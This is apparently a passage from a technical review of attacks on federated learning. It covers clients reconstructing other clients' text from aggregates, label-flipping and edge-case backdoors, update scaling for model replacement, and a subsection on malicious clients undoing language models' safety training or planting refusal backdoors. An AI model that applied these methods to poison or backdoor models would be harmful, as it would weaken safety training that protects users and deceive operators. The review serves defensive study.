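Lotto keeps the share of accomplices in a cohort close to their share in the population, but it can't reduce their share in the population. In a cohort of 100, a server that chooses participants freely needs 34 accomplices to expose any client it likes. Under Lotto, with a minimum population of 100,000, it would need about 26,000 to have 34 among the candidates in a typical round, and it would still have to wait for its target to be selected. How serious an obstacle this is depends on how hard it is to register fake clients.

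Jiang and colleagues expect registering fake clients to be expensive, since a registry usually asks for proof of identity. Hong Kong's post office, for example, requires an identity card before it issues a personal certificate. Boenisch and colleagues are more sceptical, noting that such schemes rely on the server to behave honestly while clients register their keys, and that nothing stops it from registering fake clients before training starts. Lotto avoids this problem only if the registry is independent of the server and checks applicants' identities. For a keyboard app, phone owners might have to identify themselves to an outside organisation before their phones could help train a model.

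In the repair that Nguyen and colleagues propose, clients also use verifiable random functions, with fresh randomness from a public blockchain. A client that is selected but left off the server's list can file a complaint on the blockchain and force the server to include it, which Lotto doesn't allow. But the registration step is weaker because clients register their keys with the server, so the scheme has to assume a limit on the number of fake clients.

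Later designs have not removed this dependence. *OPA* (2024) sends the clients' secret shares to a small committee instead of the whole cohort. For a random committee of 50 from a population with 1% malicious clients, it puts the chance that about a third of the committee is malicious at no more than 5 in 100,000, and the exact figure is under 1 in $10^{21}$. These figures hold only if the committee is drawn at random. Takagi and Hasegawa observe that recent protocols for correlated noise still assume an honestly chosen cohort. In their design, randomly selected clients audit trusted hardware on the server, so a repeated round is very unlikely to go unnoticed. This design also relies on a trusted registry to certify that the client list doesn't contain too many malicious members.

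There is little public evidence that any production system has adopted these repairs. Jiang and colleagues released Lotto as a software library. In 2023, Boenisch and colleagues knew of no prominent deployment with decentralised selection. They advise people who don't trust the server not to take part, or to add enough noise to protect themselves even if every other client in the cohort is fake. Most users can do either only if the software lets them.

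## A client reads the aggregate: recovering other clients' text

Clients need the new model from the server to continue training. A client that compares this model with the previous one can work out what the whole cohort contributed, then subtract its own share. It can do this alone, without breaking any rules. Secure aggregation doesn't prevent this, because it is designed to release the sum of the clients' updates.

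Under FedSGD with $c$ equally weighted clients, a client with gradient $g_{\text{own}}$ can undo the server's step and its averaging:

$$G = \frac{w_t - w_{t+1}}{\eta}, \qquad R = \frac{cG - g_{\text{own}}}{c-1}$$

$G$ is the cohort's average gradient and $R$ is the average over everyone else. In the toy round, A computes 3 × 5 − 2 = 13, the sum of B's and C's updates, but can't tell whether 13 is 4 + 9 or 6 + 7. In a cohort of two, each member can compute the other's update exactly.

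The client needs two successive models, and a phone that trains only once may receive just one. The client also needs the cohort size and the rule the server uses to compute the next model from the aggregate.

### Peeling sentences out of the sum

*Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar et al., 2026) showed how much text such a remainder can reveal. The attacker is an honest-but-curious client in a group that fine-tunes an existing language model, training it further on the members' own documents. The paper calls the scheme FedAvg, but in its basic set-up each client returns one raw gradient, which amounts to FedSGD.

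A client that reads the aggregate faces a harder problem than a server that reads one update. DAGER, the server-side attack on text, fails once the text has as many tokens as the model's hidden dimension (the length of its embeddings), which is 768 in Pythia-160M, a small open language model. Four clients that each have 32 sentences of 16 tokens together have 2,048 tokens.

The new attack works through the sum in a loop:

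1. **Find the tokens.** In Pythia, a token's row in the embedding table has a gradient only if the token occurred in somebody's text. In the main test, this revealed 866 of the 921 distinct tokens and no false ones.
2. **Propose sentences.** The attacker builds sentences one token at a time and keeps the most promising. The model's output layer also has a row for each token, and that row's gradient carries a trace of the text that came before the token. The attacker feeds a partial sentence to the model and checks how well the result matches this trace. Fluency counts for a little as well.
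3. **Verify them.** For each proposed sentence, the attacker computes the gradient it would have produced and compares this with $R$, token by token. At least three tokens must match at about the same scale, and one of them must be near the end, which weeds out fragments.
4. **Subtract them.** The attacker removes the gradients of the verified sentences from $R$ and starts again. The loop ends when a pass finds nothing new.

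The subtraction matters because sentences share words. Suppose the sum contains "The clinic moved her scan forward." and "I saw her scan." The gradients for "her" and "scan" mix both sentences and match neither. The first sentence still has four words of its own, so the attacker accepts it. The second has only "I" and "saw", which are too few for the attacker to accept it. After the attacker subtracts the first sentence, the gradients for "her" and "scan" come from the second alone, and the attacker accepts it too. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's attack on crafted models extracts records from a batch on the same principle.

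The attack also gets past DAGER's limit by using a wider layer inside the model, where the constraint is the number of distinct tokens rather than the total. The 2,048 tokens in the main test included only 921 distinct ones, which is more than 768 but few enough for the wider layer.

### How much it recovers

In that test, on film reviews, the attack recovered 100 of the 128 sentences exactly. It found 51 on the first pass and 49 more over seven further passes, and accepted no false ones. With the same numbers of clients and sentences, it recovered 123 of 128 from emails from the energy company Enron and 117 of 128 from medical papers. The emails included a home address, phone numbers, a note about a doctor's visit and a standard confidentiality notice. A "sentence" here is text cut off at 16 tokens, so it is often only the opening of a message.

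In the paper's headline result, the attack exactly recovered up to 80.2% of sentences when the sum held four times as many tokens as the hidden dimension. Only one of the main configurations has that ratio. It uses GPT-J-6B, a larger model with a hidden dimension of 4,096, and 16 clients with 64 sentences each.

Recovery falls as the sum grows. The table shows this for Pythia-160M on film reviews.

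| Sentences in the sum | Maximum length | Tokens relative to hidden dimension | Recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 16 tokens | 2.7 times | 78% |
| 512 | 8 tokens | 5.3 times | 41–43% |
| 512 | 16 tokens | 10.7 times | 8% |

At 512 short sentences, it made little difference whether the sentences came from more clients or from more text per client. The number of sentences in the sum seems to matter, not the number of clients.

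Shrikanth and colleagues also claim 100% precision, meaning that every sentence the attack accepts is genuine. That held in their tests on film reviews, but not in their test of longer texts, which used four clients with eight emails each. The attack recovered everything at lengths of up to 48 tokens. At 64 tokens, only 80% of the accepted sentences were correct, and at 96 tokens only 66.7%, while recovery also dropped sharply. A real attacker would not have the original texts to check against, and so could not tell which third of the output was wrong.

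The attack takes little compute. On a single graphics processor, it took 34 to 69 seconds for 32 sentences of eight tokens and 11 to 19 minutes for 64 sentences of 16 tokens. The three older attacks in the comparison, including DAGER and SOMP, recovered no sentences exactly in any main configuration. Requiring exact recovery is harsh on DAGER, which can't recover the last token of a sentence in this kind of training and so scores zero even when it gets every other token right.

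### What stops it

Clipping had no effect on the attack, which still recovered 100 of 128 sentences. This is expected because clipping shrinks a gradient without changing its direction, and the attack fits a scale to each sentence. Adding random noise to the shared gradients reduced exact recovery to zero at every noise level tested.

Noise defeats this attack, but that protection may not last. Noise also defeated DAGER until TIGER replaced DAGER's strict test with a more tolerant one. The verification step here also uses tight tolerances, so a successor with looser ones might work despite some noise.

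The attack also failed when the server used FedAdam, which passes the average through an optimiser before applying it. In the first round, this optimiser makes nearly all the weight changes about the same size, so a client sees little more than whether each weight went up or down. Shrikanth and colleagues caution that an attack designed for that optimiser might still work.

More surprisingly, recovery stayed the same across 20 FedAvg configurations with different numbers of local steps and learning rates, even though local steps had weakened the attacks with crafted models. The result probably holds only while the steps are small enough to leave the model almost unchanged.

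The attack works in fewer settings than its title suggests. The clients fine-tuned all the model's weights, whereas many projects train only a small add-on. The full method also needs a "parallel-residual" model such as Pythia or GPT-J, in which the two main parts of each block run side by side instead of one after the other. This lets the attacker calculate in advance how the first block's wide layer responds to each token, regardless of the surrounding text. A reduced version for other designs did much worse. On GPT-2, it accepted 57 sentences across all tests, of which 38 were correct, and found none in the largest sums. On Mistral-7B, it recovered seven of 32 sentences.

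The main configurations had between four and 32 clients. A group of hospitals or law firms could be that size, but Google's keyboard has trained with cohorts of 6,500 phones. A successful attack doesn't reveal which client a sentence came from, unless the cohort has only two members or the text itself identifies the client.

### Earlier attacks by clients

Researchers began to worry about curious clients soon after federated learning appeared. *Deep Models Under the GAN* (Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz, 2017) describes an attack that uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces fakes and another judges them. The attacker uses the shared model as the judge.

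Suppose the victim has images of the digits 1 and 3, and the attacker has only 1s. The attacker trains a generator until the shared model classifies the generator's output as 3s. The attacker then adds these fakes to its own training data under a third label that no other client uses. The victim's next round of training has to separate real 3s from the fakes, which puts more detail about 3s into the model. The attacker sends correctly formed messages throughout.

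Hitaj and colleagues tested this attack on handwritten digits and on 400 photographs of 40 people, and declared federated learning "fundamentally broken". This overstated the result, because the GAN produces a typical member of a class rather than a real training record. Melis, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning*, pointed out that the generated faces resemble the training photographs only because each class contains photographs of one person. When they used a GAN on the class "female", they got a generic woman's face. The attack also assumes that one participant holds all the examples of the target class. Enthoven and Al-Ars add that averaging over many clients reduces the attacker's influence.

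Hitaj and colleagues were right that secure aggregation protects clients from the server but not from each other. They also showed that differential privacy for single records does not prevent this attack, because it hides whether a particular photograph was in the data but not what all the photographs have in common. Researchers still study this kind of attacker. *Local Layer-wise Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2026) proposes a defence against a curious client that uses a GAN. *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (2025) studies a client that manipulates its own updates to make the changes in the global model more revealing.

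Melis and colleagues used the subtraction described above. In one test, two participants trained a model on people's check-ins on Foursquare, an app for sharing locations. The embedding gradients revealed which places occurred in each of the victim's batches. If all the places in a known person's record occurred in the same batch, the attacker concluded that the record was in the data. The attack never missed a record that was there, but it sometimes flagged records that weren't. With 100 records per batch, 99% of the records it flagged were in the data. With 2,000 per batch, only 62% were, because a large batch contains so many places that it can include all the places in an absent record by chance.

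Their second attack detects properties unrelated to the model's purpose. The attacker computes gradients on its own photographs, some with the property and some without, trains a classifier to tell the two kinds of gradient apart, and applies it to the remainder $R$. In a model that was learning to distinguish men from women, the classifier detected batches of people in sunglasses with an AUC of 1.0. (The AUC is the chance that the attacker ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) The attacker could also tell when a particular person began to appear in the victim's photographs.

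This attack also becomes less accurate as the number of participants grows. With 12 participants, the AUC on photographs was about 0.8, and it fell further with more. However, the attacker could still detect some online reviewers' writing among 30 participants, probably because those reviewers used unusual combinations of words. Under FedAvg, with three to five participants, the attack detected two of the faces the researchers tried but missed two others.

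Noise that hides a client's entire contribution would in principle limit all these attacks, but it needs large cohorts of clients. When Melis and colleagues tried it with up to 30 participants, the model never learned its task. Shrikanth and colleagues report how noise affected text recovery but don't report its effect on the model.

### What the sum tells the server

A server behind secure aggregation sees the same sum as the clients, so it can use that sum in similar ways. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) found that a malicious server could still use summed gradients alone to learn what kind of data the clients held. It is harder to answer whether the server can learn anything about one particular client.

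*How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?* (2022) derived an upper limit on how much information leaks. The limit is proportional to the number of training rounds and inversely proportional to the number of clients, so doubling both leaves it unchanged.

Ngo, Östman and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Aggregation Is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks*, studied the worst case and found weaker privacy. In their setup, the server must decide which of two candidate updates a client sent in a single round, with the other clients' updates acting as noise. If the candidates differ at every weight by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, the server is wrong 48% of the time when there is only one weight. With 10,000 weights and independent noise, it is wrong less than once in a million, because the small differences add up. Real updates are not independent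 from weight to weight, but in experiments on census records and handwritten digits the server still rarely mistook either candidate for the other.

The server must already have the two candidates and a good idea of how the other clients' updates vary, so the result doesn't mean that it can read a client's data out of the sum. It still shows that other clients' updates are no substitute for deliberate noise, especially in large models.

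*The Geometry of Privacy* (Arroyo Galende, Apellániz and colleagues, 2026) separates two reasons why an attack on the sum may fail. The client's update may not stand out, or it may stand out but not identify any particular record. In the toy round, C's update of 9 is 60% of the total of 15, while A's update of 2 is only 13%, so C is more exposed. The direction of the other clients' updates also matters. If they had totaled −8, the sum would be 1, and a little noise would hide C's contribution.

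*Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026) tested secure aggregation in a search for patterns of immune-cell activity across several institutions, which used a statistical method rather than a neural network. When a curious coordinator saw each institution's result separately, it could infer with an AUC of 0.906 which donors had taken part. With secure aggregation, it saw only the merged result, and the AUC fell to 0.609. Small institutions gained the most, since without secure aggregation the AUC rose from 0.61 with 130 donors per site to 0.98 with 20. But one of the merged patterns was still related to the donors' ancestry, which secure aggregation could not hide.

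A server that watches many rounds can also trace a property to a particular client. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) uses a linear detector, so the score for a sum of updates is the sum of the clients' individual scores. Because the cohort changes between rounds, the server gets different sums and can solve for each client's score, as it could for A, B and C's updates in the last section. It solves for one number per client instead of millions, which proved more accurate than reconstructing every update first.

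## A client trains on poisoned data

A client can change the aggregate as well as read it. The weakest way to change it is data poisoning, in which the client runs the prescribed training correctly but on data that an attacker has corrupted. The attacker can do this without breaking into the client's software, for example by typing misleading text into a phone or adding false records to a hospital's database.

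*A Survey on Federated Learning Poisoning Attacks and Defenses* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) divides poisoning into untargeted attacks, which aim to make the model worse in general, and targeted attacks, which aim to make it fail on one class of inputs or to plant a backdoor.

The simplest technique is label flipping, which changes the labels of training examples but not the examples themselves. An attacker who relabels every handwritten 1 as a 7 teaches the model to misread 1s. The attacker can also degrade the model in general by flipping every label, such as swapping 0 with 9, 1 with 8 and so on.

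To create a backdoor, the attacker adds a trigger to some training examples and pairs them with the output it wants. A chatbot's training data might contain a few questions with the meaningless string "cf", each paired with the same false answer. The trained model then answers normally unless a question contains "cf", so tests on ordinary questions don't reveal the backdoor.

### Dilution, and how rare inputs escape it

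Averaging weakens all of these attacks. Suppose C's corrupted data in the toy round produce an update of −6 instead of +9. The mean drops from 5 to 0, and the model stays at 10. In a cohort of 100 where the other 99 updates average +5, the same −6 lowers the mean only to 4.89. Honest clients also repair the damage in the next round, when they train the shifted model on their own data and move it back.

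A backdoor for rare inputs can survive this repair. Suppose an attacker controls one of the 100 clients in a cohort and wants to raise one weight from 0 to 1. After averaging, the weight rises by only 0.01. If the honest clients' data also involve that weight, their training pushes it back towards 0. If not, the weight stays at 0.01 until the attacker's next turn, when it rises a little further. In a real network, most inputs share most of the weights, so honest training still interferes somewhat with the backdoor.

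Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, built "edge-case" backdoors from inputs that a normal model would classify correctly but that hardly ever occur in the training or test data.

| Task | Clients | Cohort | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs | 200 | 10 | Southwest Airlines planes become "truck" |
| Handwritten digits | 3,383 | 30 | 7s from old Swedish church records become "1" |
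| ImageNet photographs | 1,000 | 10 | People in traditional dress get an unrelated label |
| Mood of tweets | 1,948 | 10 | Praise for the director Yorgos Lanthimos becomes "negative" |
| Next word on Reddit | 80,000 | 100 | Sentences about Athens end in negative words |

The backdoors worked when 0.5% to 1% of clients were malicious. In many runs, however, the attacker was scheduled to take part in every tenth round instead of being selected at random.

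To test the role of rarity, the researchers gave some honest clients correctly labelled copies of the rare examples. The attack weakened on all five tasks, which supports the explanation, but it was still fairly strong when honest clients held half the copies.

The version of the attack that used only poisoned data got past a limit on the size of updates. It mostly failed against Krum, a rule that accepts only the update most similar to the others. But Krum also rejected updates from honest clients with unusual data. When ten honest clients held correctly labelled Southwest photographs, Krum never accepted their updates, which could have erased the backdoor.

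Wang and colleagues also proved that, under mild conditions, a network can be given a backdoor if slightly altered inputs can fool it, as they can most networks. Larger networks were easier to backdoor in their tests, which is worrying for language models because they are large.

### How many clients can an attacker control?

How well dilution protects a model depends on the attacker's share of the clients. Earlier studies of untargeted poisoning typically assumed a share of 20% to 50%, and a study of label flipping that Liang and colleagues cite assumed 10% to 40%. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argued that such shares are unrealistic in production. For a keyboard app with a billion installations, an attacker would have to control 250 million phones to reach 25%.

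One estimate puts the realistic maximum share of compromised clients at 0.1% for an attacker who only poisons data, and at 0.01% for one who breaks into devices and manipulates their updates. To control many phones, an attacker would have to buy them at about $25 each, rent a large botnet, or compromise a popular app. The attacker would then have to evade security checks and keep up with frequent changes to the training software. A team capable of this would have as much reason to commit bank fraud or spread ransomware instead. An insider at the app's developer could reach far more phones, but could probably control the server too.

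These shares come from surveys and discussions among experts, not from measurements. Even 0.1% of a billion phones is a million. Several of the listed costs arise only when an attacker breaks into devices, which data poisoning doesn't require. The argument also assumes that the operator already keeps out large numbers of fake accounts.

### What 0.1% can do

Shejwalkar and colleagues then tested label flipping at the share they considered realistic. The table shows the results with plain averaging and no defence.

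| Dataset | Clients | Cohort | Poisoned clients | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 34,000 | 50 | 34 | 83.4% | 81.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 1,000 | 25 | 1 | 86.6% | 85.1% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 5,000 | 25 | 5 | 85.4% | 85.3% |

The losses are small even though each poisoned client had 20,000 to 50,000 mislabelled examples, while an honest client had roughly 20 to 50 examples. The main reason is that clients are selected at random. With 0.1% of clients poisoned and 50 selected per round, only about one round in 20 includes a poisoned client, and the rounds in between undo much of the damage.

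The paper gives the loss on FEMNIST as two points in its introduction but about five in its results. Either figure might matter commercially. To explain why untargeted attacks deserve study, it calls a fall from 85% to between 78% and 82% significant, because a competitor could profit from it and the operator might never notice.

A server can limit the damage with a simple defence called norm-bounding, which clips each update, as differential privacy does, but adds no noise. With this defence, no attack using a realistic share of poisoned clients reduced accuracy by more than one point on any of the three datasets. Even with 1% of clients poisoned, accuracy fell by less than one point in most settings. More elaborate rules for filtering updates did no better at these shares. Another simple measure is to cap the number of examples a client may train on, because larger sets of mislabelled data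 produce larger and more harmful updates.

From this the researchers concluded that production systems with many phones are highly robust, and that the field had exaggerated the threat. Two of the four authors worked at Google, whose keyboard is the paper's main example of such a system. The experiments cover only untargeted poisoning, and the researchers concede in an appendix that simple label flipping can plant a backdoor despite state-of-the-art defences. The results therefore count against earlier claims that a single bad client could ruin a model, but not against the backdoor attack in *Attack of the Tails*.

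### Backdoors under realistic conditions

Chen and colleagues re-tested six backdoor attacks in 2026, including the edge-case attack. They used 100 clients, of which 1% to 10% were malicious, and drew random cohorts of ten. The clients differed in their data, computing power and connections. The server used FedAvg without a defence, and the attackers could not scale up their updates.

Attacks that had looked almost universally strong in idealised tests now gave mixed results. On Texas100, a set of hospital records, the edge-case attack remained effective, while three others mostly failed. On Purchase100, a set of shopping records, one attack succeeded at a particular share of malicious clients, but the model's ordinary accuracy also collapsed at that share, which an operator would notice. Several attacks still worked well on photographs and text.

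This is evidence that backdoors remain a threat at a share of 1%, but that is ten times what Shejwalkar and colleagues considered realistic. Chen and colleagues left out their results on untargeted attacks because they were incomplete, so their paper neither confirms nor refutes the earlier conclusion.

Seven of the nine industrial platforms examined list no defence against poisoning. This may be less serious than it sounds, because five of the seven support differential privacy, which includes clipping, a limit on the size of each client's update. Clipping is effective against pure data poisoning even when it happens on the client's device, because the client still runs the prescribed software. But the edge-case attack also got past a size limit.

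### Language models and safety training

The most worrying recent results concern instruction tuning, which trains an existing language model on pairs of instructions and good responses. Some of these pairs teach the model to refuse harmful requests. Organisations that can't pool such data can use federated learning instead, usually to train a small add-on called a LoRA adapter rather than the whole model.

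Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, showed that a few clients can undo this safety training. They tuned Llama2-7B over 100 rounds with ten clients, three of them malicious, and three clients took part in each round. The malicious clients followed the protocol but trained on harmful requests paired with compliant answers. Attackers could take these pairs from a public dataset meant for safety research or have another language model write them.

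The researchers then sent the finished model a standard set of harmful requests. A classifier called MD-Judge rated 66% of the responses safe without an attack. This fell to 26% when the attack used the public data and to 11% when it used the generated data. The model's helpfulness score on ordinary questions barely changed, so a routine quality check would have missed the attack.

Six existing defences raised the share of safe responses by at most about five percentage points. Most of them rely on detecting updates that differ from the rest, but the malicious updates don't stand out because harmful answers and ordinary helpful answers both train the model to respond in detail rather than refuse.

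Repairing the model afterwards worked much better. When the server tuned it for another 500 steps on 1,000 safe examples, the share of safe responses in the test with public data rose to 84%, higher than without an attack. The server doesn't need to identify the malicious clients, but it must know which behaviour to repair, so this defence may not remove a backdoor whose trigger nobody knows.

Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-FedLLM*, found the newer Llama3.1-8B just as vulnerable. With 20% of clients malicious, its share of safe responses fell from 76% to 21%, and with 50% it fell to 8%. They also built a simple classifier to recognise malicious updates, trained beforehand on labelled examples of good and bad ones. With 30% of clients malicious, the classifier brought the share back to between 66% and 77%, while the best of seven conventional defences reached only 21%.

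This is consistent with the finding that malicious updates don't stand out, because the older defences compare a round's updates only with each other, whereas this classifier was trained on examples of attacks. It could therefore miss a new kind of attack. It also requires the server to have access to each client's update, which secure aggregation prevents.

Poisoned data can also make a model refuse harmless questions. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh trained Llama2-7B to refuse such questions when they were about a chosen group, such as men, lawyers or supporters of the Democratic Party. The attack data pair questions about the group with refusals and the same questions about other groups with normal answers, so the model learns to refuse based on the group rather than the question.

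The test ran for 30 rounds with ten clients, each holding 500 examples. When 10% of clients were malicious, data poisoning alone made the model refuse 59% of questions on the targeted topics, but fewer than 10% on others. A filter for harmful output can't catch these refusals, because they contain nothing harmful. In a separate test without federated learning, a medical chatbot built on a poisoned adapter refused 23% of questions from patients who gave their ethnicity as South Asian.

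### Honest clients with poisoned data

A client can train on poisoned data even if its owner is honest. Organisations often train language models on public datasets, crowd-sourced examples or logs of conversations, and an attacker can plant poisoned examples there. *Back to the Drawing Board* examines how many devices an attacker can take over, but one poisoned source can reach many honest clients at once. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) cites estimates that planting such data costs no more than $100.

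The experiments used two 7-billion-parameter models, with ten honest clients and 100 rounds. The trigger was either a string such as "cf" or the ordinary word "Firstly".

| Clients with poisoned data | Share of poisoned examples | How often the trigger worked |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 2% | Over 70% |
| All ten | 6% or more | About 95% |
| One | 10% | Under 1% |
| Four | 10% | Over 60% |

Averaging dilutes poisoned data well when one client holds all of it, because updates from nine clean clients outweigh those from one poisoned client. This dilution fails when every client holds a little of the same poison, since their updates then push the model in the same direction and averaging preserves what they share. Two existing defences worked while fewer than half the clients were affected, but failed once a majority were.

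The single tainted client had almost no effect here, whereas the attack by Al Mamun and colleagues succeeded with 10% of clients malicious. Those clients trained on data built for the attack, while the tainted client here held mostly clean examples. Al Mamun and colleagues also argue that refusals are especially easy to induce because a safety-trained model has already learned to refuse.

If honest clients hold poisoned data, cleaning the data makes more sense than excluding the clients. *ProtegoFed* (2026), by Zhao, Hu and colleagues, proposes that clients work together to remove poisoned examples, using the gradients those examples produce to identify them. *FedDetox* (2026) proposes filtering data on the device to address a related problem, in which clients unknowingly hold toxic text from web pages or chat logs. Such text can weaken a model's safety training even if nobody intended an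 attack.

### Phones and institutions

The conclusion of *Back to the Drawing Board* still looks sound for the case it tested, in which an attacker tries to degrade the overall performance of a model trained on a very large number of phones. None of the newer results contradicts it for that case, but none comes from a test at that scale. All the evidence on both sides comes from simulations, which can't measure how often anyone poisons a deployed system.

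The conclusion is much less secure when the clients are a handful of institutions. In the experiment by Ye and colleagues, at least one malicious client takes part in about 71% of rounds and supplies a third of that round's aggregate. In the FEMNIST test, a poisoned client takes part in about 5% of rounds and is one of 50 clients in the round.

Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated 50 institutions, some of whose customers or patients supplied mislabelled data, and found no effect even with plain averaging. They did not test a malicious institution, which they considered unlikely because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their systems. That seems a fair argument against deliberate sabotage by a bank or hospital, but contracts and professional maintenance offer little protection when several members have unknowingly trained on the same poisoned public dataset.

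## A client enlarges its update

Averaging dilutes a poisoned update only if that update is about as large as everyone else's. An attacker who controls a client's software can multiply the update before sending it, which cancels out the server's division when it averages. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit et al., 2018) calls this model replacement, because one client can replace the global model with its own in a single round.

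### Undoing the average

In the toy round, the model stands at 10, and suppose A wants it at 40. The mean update then has to be +30, so the three updates have to add up to 90. B and C contribute 4 and 9, so A sends 90 − 4 − 9 = 77. The server computes (77 + 4 + 9)/3 = 30, and the model lands on 40. In general, if $c$ equally weighted clients take part and A wants the model to become $X$, A sends

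$$\Delta_A = c\,(X - w_t) - \sum_{k \neq A} \Delta_k$$

Blanco-Justicia and colleagues show that the same attack works against any fixed weighted average, using a short proof from earlier work on faulty machines.

A doesn't know the other clients' updates when it sends its own. If it ignores them and sends 3 × 30 = 90, the model overshoots to 44.3. This error almost disappears late in training. Early on, all clients teach the model the same common patterns, such as frequent words, so their updates add up. Once the model has learned these, each client's update mostly reflects the peculiarities of its own data, and the updates largely cancel. If B and C then send +0.4 and −0.3, A's 90 puts the model at 40.03. A can also estimate the sum of the others' updates from an earlier round by subtracting its own update from that round's aggregate, as a curious client does.

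Some servers apply only part of the average in each round, so a malicious client has to multiply its update by more than the size of the cohort. The multiplier doesn't have to be exact, because a smaller one still moves the model most of the way to the client's target.

### What one client achieved in 2018

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested the attack on two models that are small by today's standards. One learned to classify photographs from 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. The attacker wanted it to label cars as birds if they were green, had racing stripes or stood in front of a striped wall. The other learned to predict the next word from the posts of 83,293 Reddit users, 100 of whom took part in each round. The attacker wanted it to complete certain sentences with a chosen word, for example "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". Ordinary inputs can trigger these backdoors,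 so users can set them off without knowing it.

When the server selected a single attacker in a single round, the backdoor worked almost 100% of the time immediately afterwards, and the model's ordinary accuracy didn't change. An attacker who only poisoned its data in that round failed. One enlarged update could plant ten sentence backdoors, each of which worked at least 90% of the time.

Honest training then weakened the backdoors at different speeds. Even a weak backdoor that completed "like driving" with "Jeep" stayed effective for more than 20 rounds. Backdoors planted very early vanished quickly, while those planted after the first 1,000 of 10,000 rounds tended to last a long time. The striped-wall backdoor outlasted the green-car one, probably because honest clients' photographs looked more like the green cars than the striped wall.

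An attacker with several clients gets selected more often and can renew the backdoor. On photographs, enlarging the updates of 1% of clients worked as well as poisoning the data of 20%. On Reddit posts, eight clients with enlarged updates were enough to make the backdoor work half the time, on average over 100 rounds. Data poisoning needed 400 clients for this according to the paper's introduction, but 2.5% of clients, or about 2,000, according to its results. Eight clients are about 0.01% of the total, the share that *Back to the Drawing Board* later considered realistic for attackers who break into devices. Dilution therefore does not protect against enlarged updates, even when attackers control a realistic share of clients.

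The photograph test made the attack look somewhat more effective than it was. Only the attacker had pictures of cars with the chosen feature, and the researchers measured success on three held-out pictures per feature, rotated and cropped into 1,000 versions.

More recent papers are more critical of model replacement. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) calls it highly effective but less realistic in practical systems. In *SoK* (2025), Zhang, Liu and colleagues compared 15 attacks against 17 defences. On photographs, model replacement triggered its backdoor 57% of the time, averaged over the defences, compared with 74% for data poisoning, in which clients train on marked and mislabelled images. They attribute the lower rate to the many settings an attacker has to tune for model replacement. Every client also took part in every round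 of their tests, which probably favoured data poisoning because the poisoned clients were never absent.

### Claiming more data or more clients

A client can also gain influence without sending a huge update by overstating its number of examples. Suppose A sends +30 and claims 98 times as many examples as it has. The weights become 98%, 1% and 1%, the weighted mean is 29.5, and the model moves to 39.5. A false count can't move the model further than A's own update would, but it lets A send an update of only 30 instead of 77.

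*Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) notes that a client can also inflate its count of training examples by copying its dataset. A server could prevent this by capping the count or weighting all clients equally. With equal weights, though, an attacker gains influence by running more clients.

Fung and colleagues demonstrated this with ten honest clients, each holding images of one handwritten digit. They added Sybils that trained on 1s labelled as 7s.

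| | No Sybils | 1 Sybil | 2 Sybils |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest clients | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1s classified correctly | 96.5% | 60.7% | 0% |
| 1s classified as 7s | 0% | 35.9% | 96.2% |
| Other digits classified correctly | 90.2% | 89.4% | 88.8% |

Two Sybils were enough because only one honest client had any 1s. The attacker has to outweigh only the clients whose data contradict the attack, and there may be far fewer of these than there are clients in the whole cohort. If all ten honest clients had held 1s, two Sybils would have achieved much less.

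The paper's defence, FoolsGold, identifies likely Sybils by how similar their updates are. Sybils share a goal, so their updates point in more similar directions than those of honest clients, which have different data. The server sums each client's updates over the rounds, measures the angles between these totals, and gives less weight to clients whose totals point in nearly the same direction. It uses angles because an attacker can easily change an update's length but can't change its direction much without weakening the attack.

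Unlike many defences, FoolsGold works without an estimate of the number of attackers. But it needs a history for each client, which a server doesn't have for phones that take part once. It also can't detect a lone attacker, because it looks for clients with similar updates, and it may penalise honest clients whose data is similar. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, it often did more harm than good. Under data poisoning, the digit model's average accuracy was 50% with FoolsGold and 90% with plain averaging.

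### Capping the size of an update

The simplest defence against enlargement is the norm-bounding from the last section. With a limit of 5, the server shrinks A's 77 to 5 and C's 9 to 5. The mean is then (5 + 4 + 5)/3 = 4.7, and the model moves to 14.7 instead of 40. The server has to enforce the limit itself, because an attacker who controls a client's software can skip any clipping done there.

A limit on update size doesn't stop attackers who stay just below it, which is easy because the server usually tells clients the limit. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested clipping combined with noise in cohorts of 1,000 clients, and an attacker controlling 50 of them could still plant some of the backdoors. Half of the ten backdoor sentences needed a larger update than one of the tested limits allowed. Stricter limits and stronger noise stopped the attack but made the model much worse at predicting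 ordinary text.

When a client plants a backdoor by training normally on poisoned data, its update is of ordinary size, so a limit on update size hardly affects the attack. In Zhang's benchmark, clipping raised the digit model's average accuracy under model poisoning from 62% to 78%, but lowered data poisoning's success rate only from 77% to 76%.

### Discarding outliers

Other defences replace the average with a rule that gives extreme updates little or no influence. With the trimmed mean, the server sorts the clients' values for each weight, drops a fixed number at both ends and averages the rest. If four honest clients return 2, 4, 6 and 9 for a weight and an attacker returns 77, the plain mean is 19.6. The trimmed mean drops 2 and 77 and gives 6.3, close to the honest mean of 5.25. It would still be 6.3 if the attacker sent 7,700.

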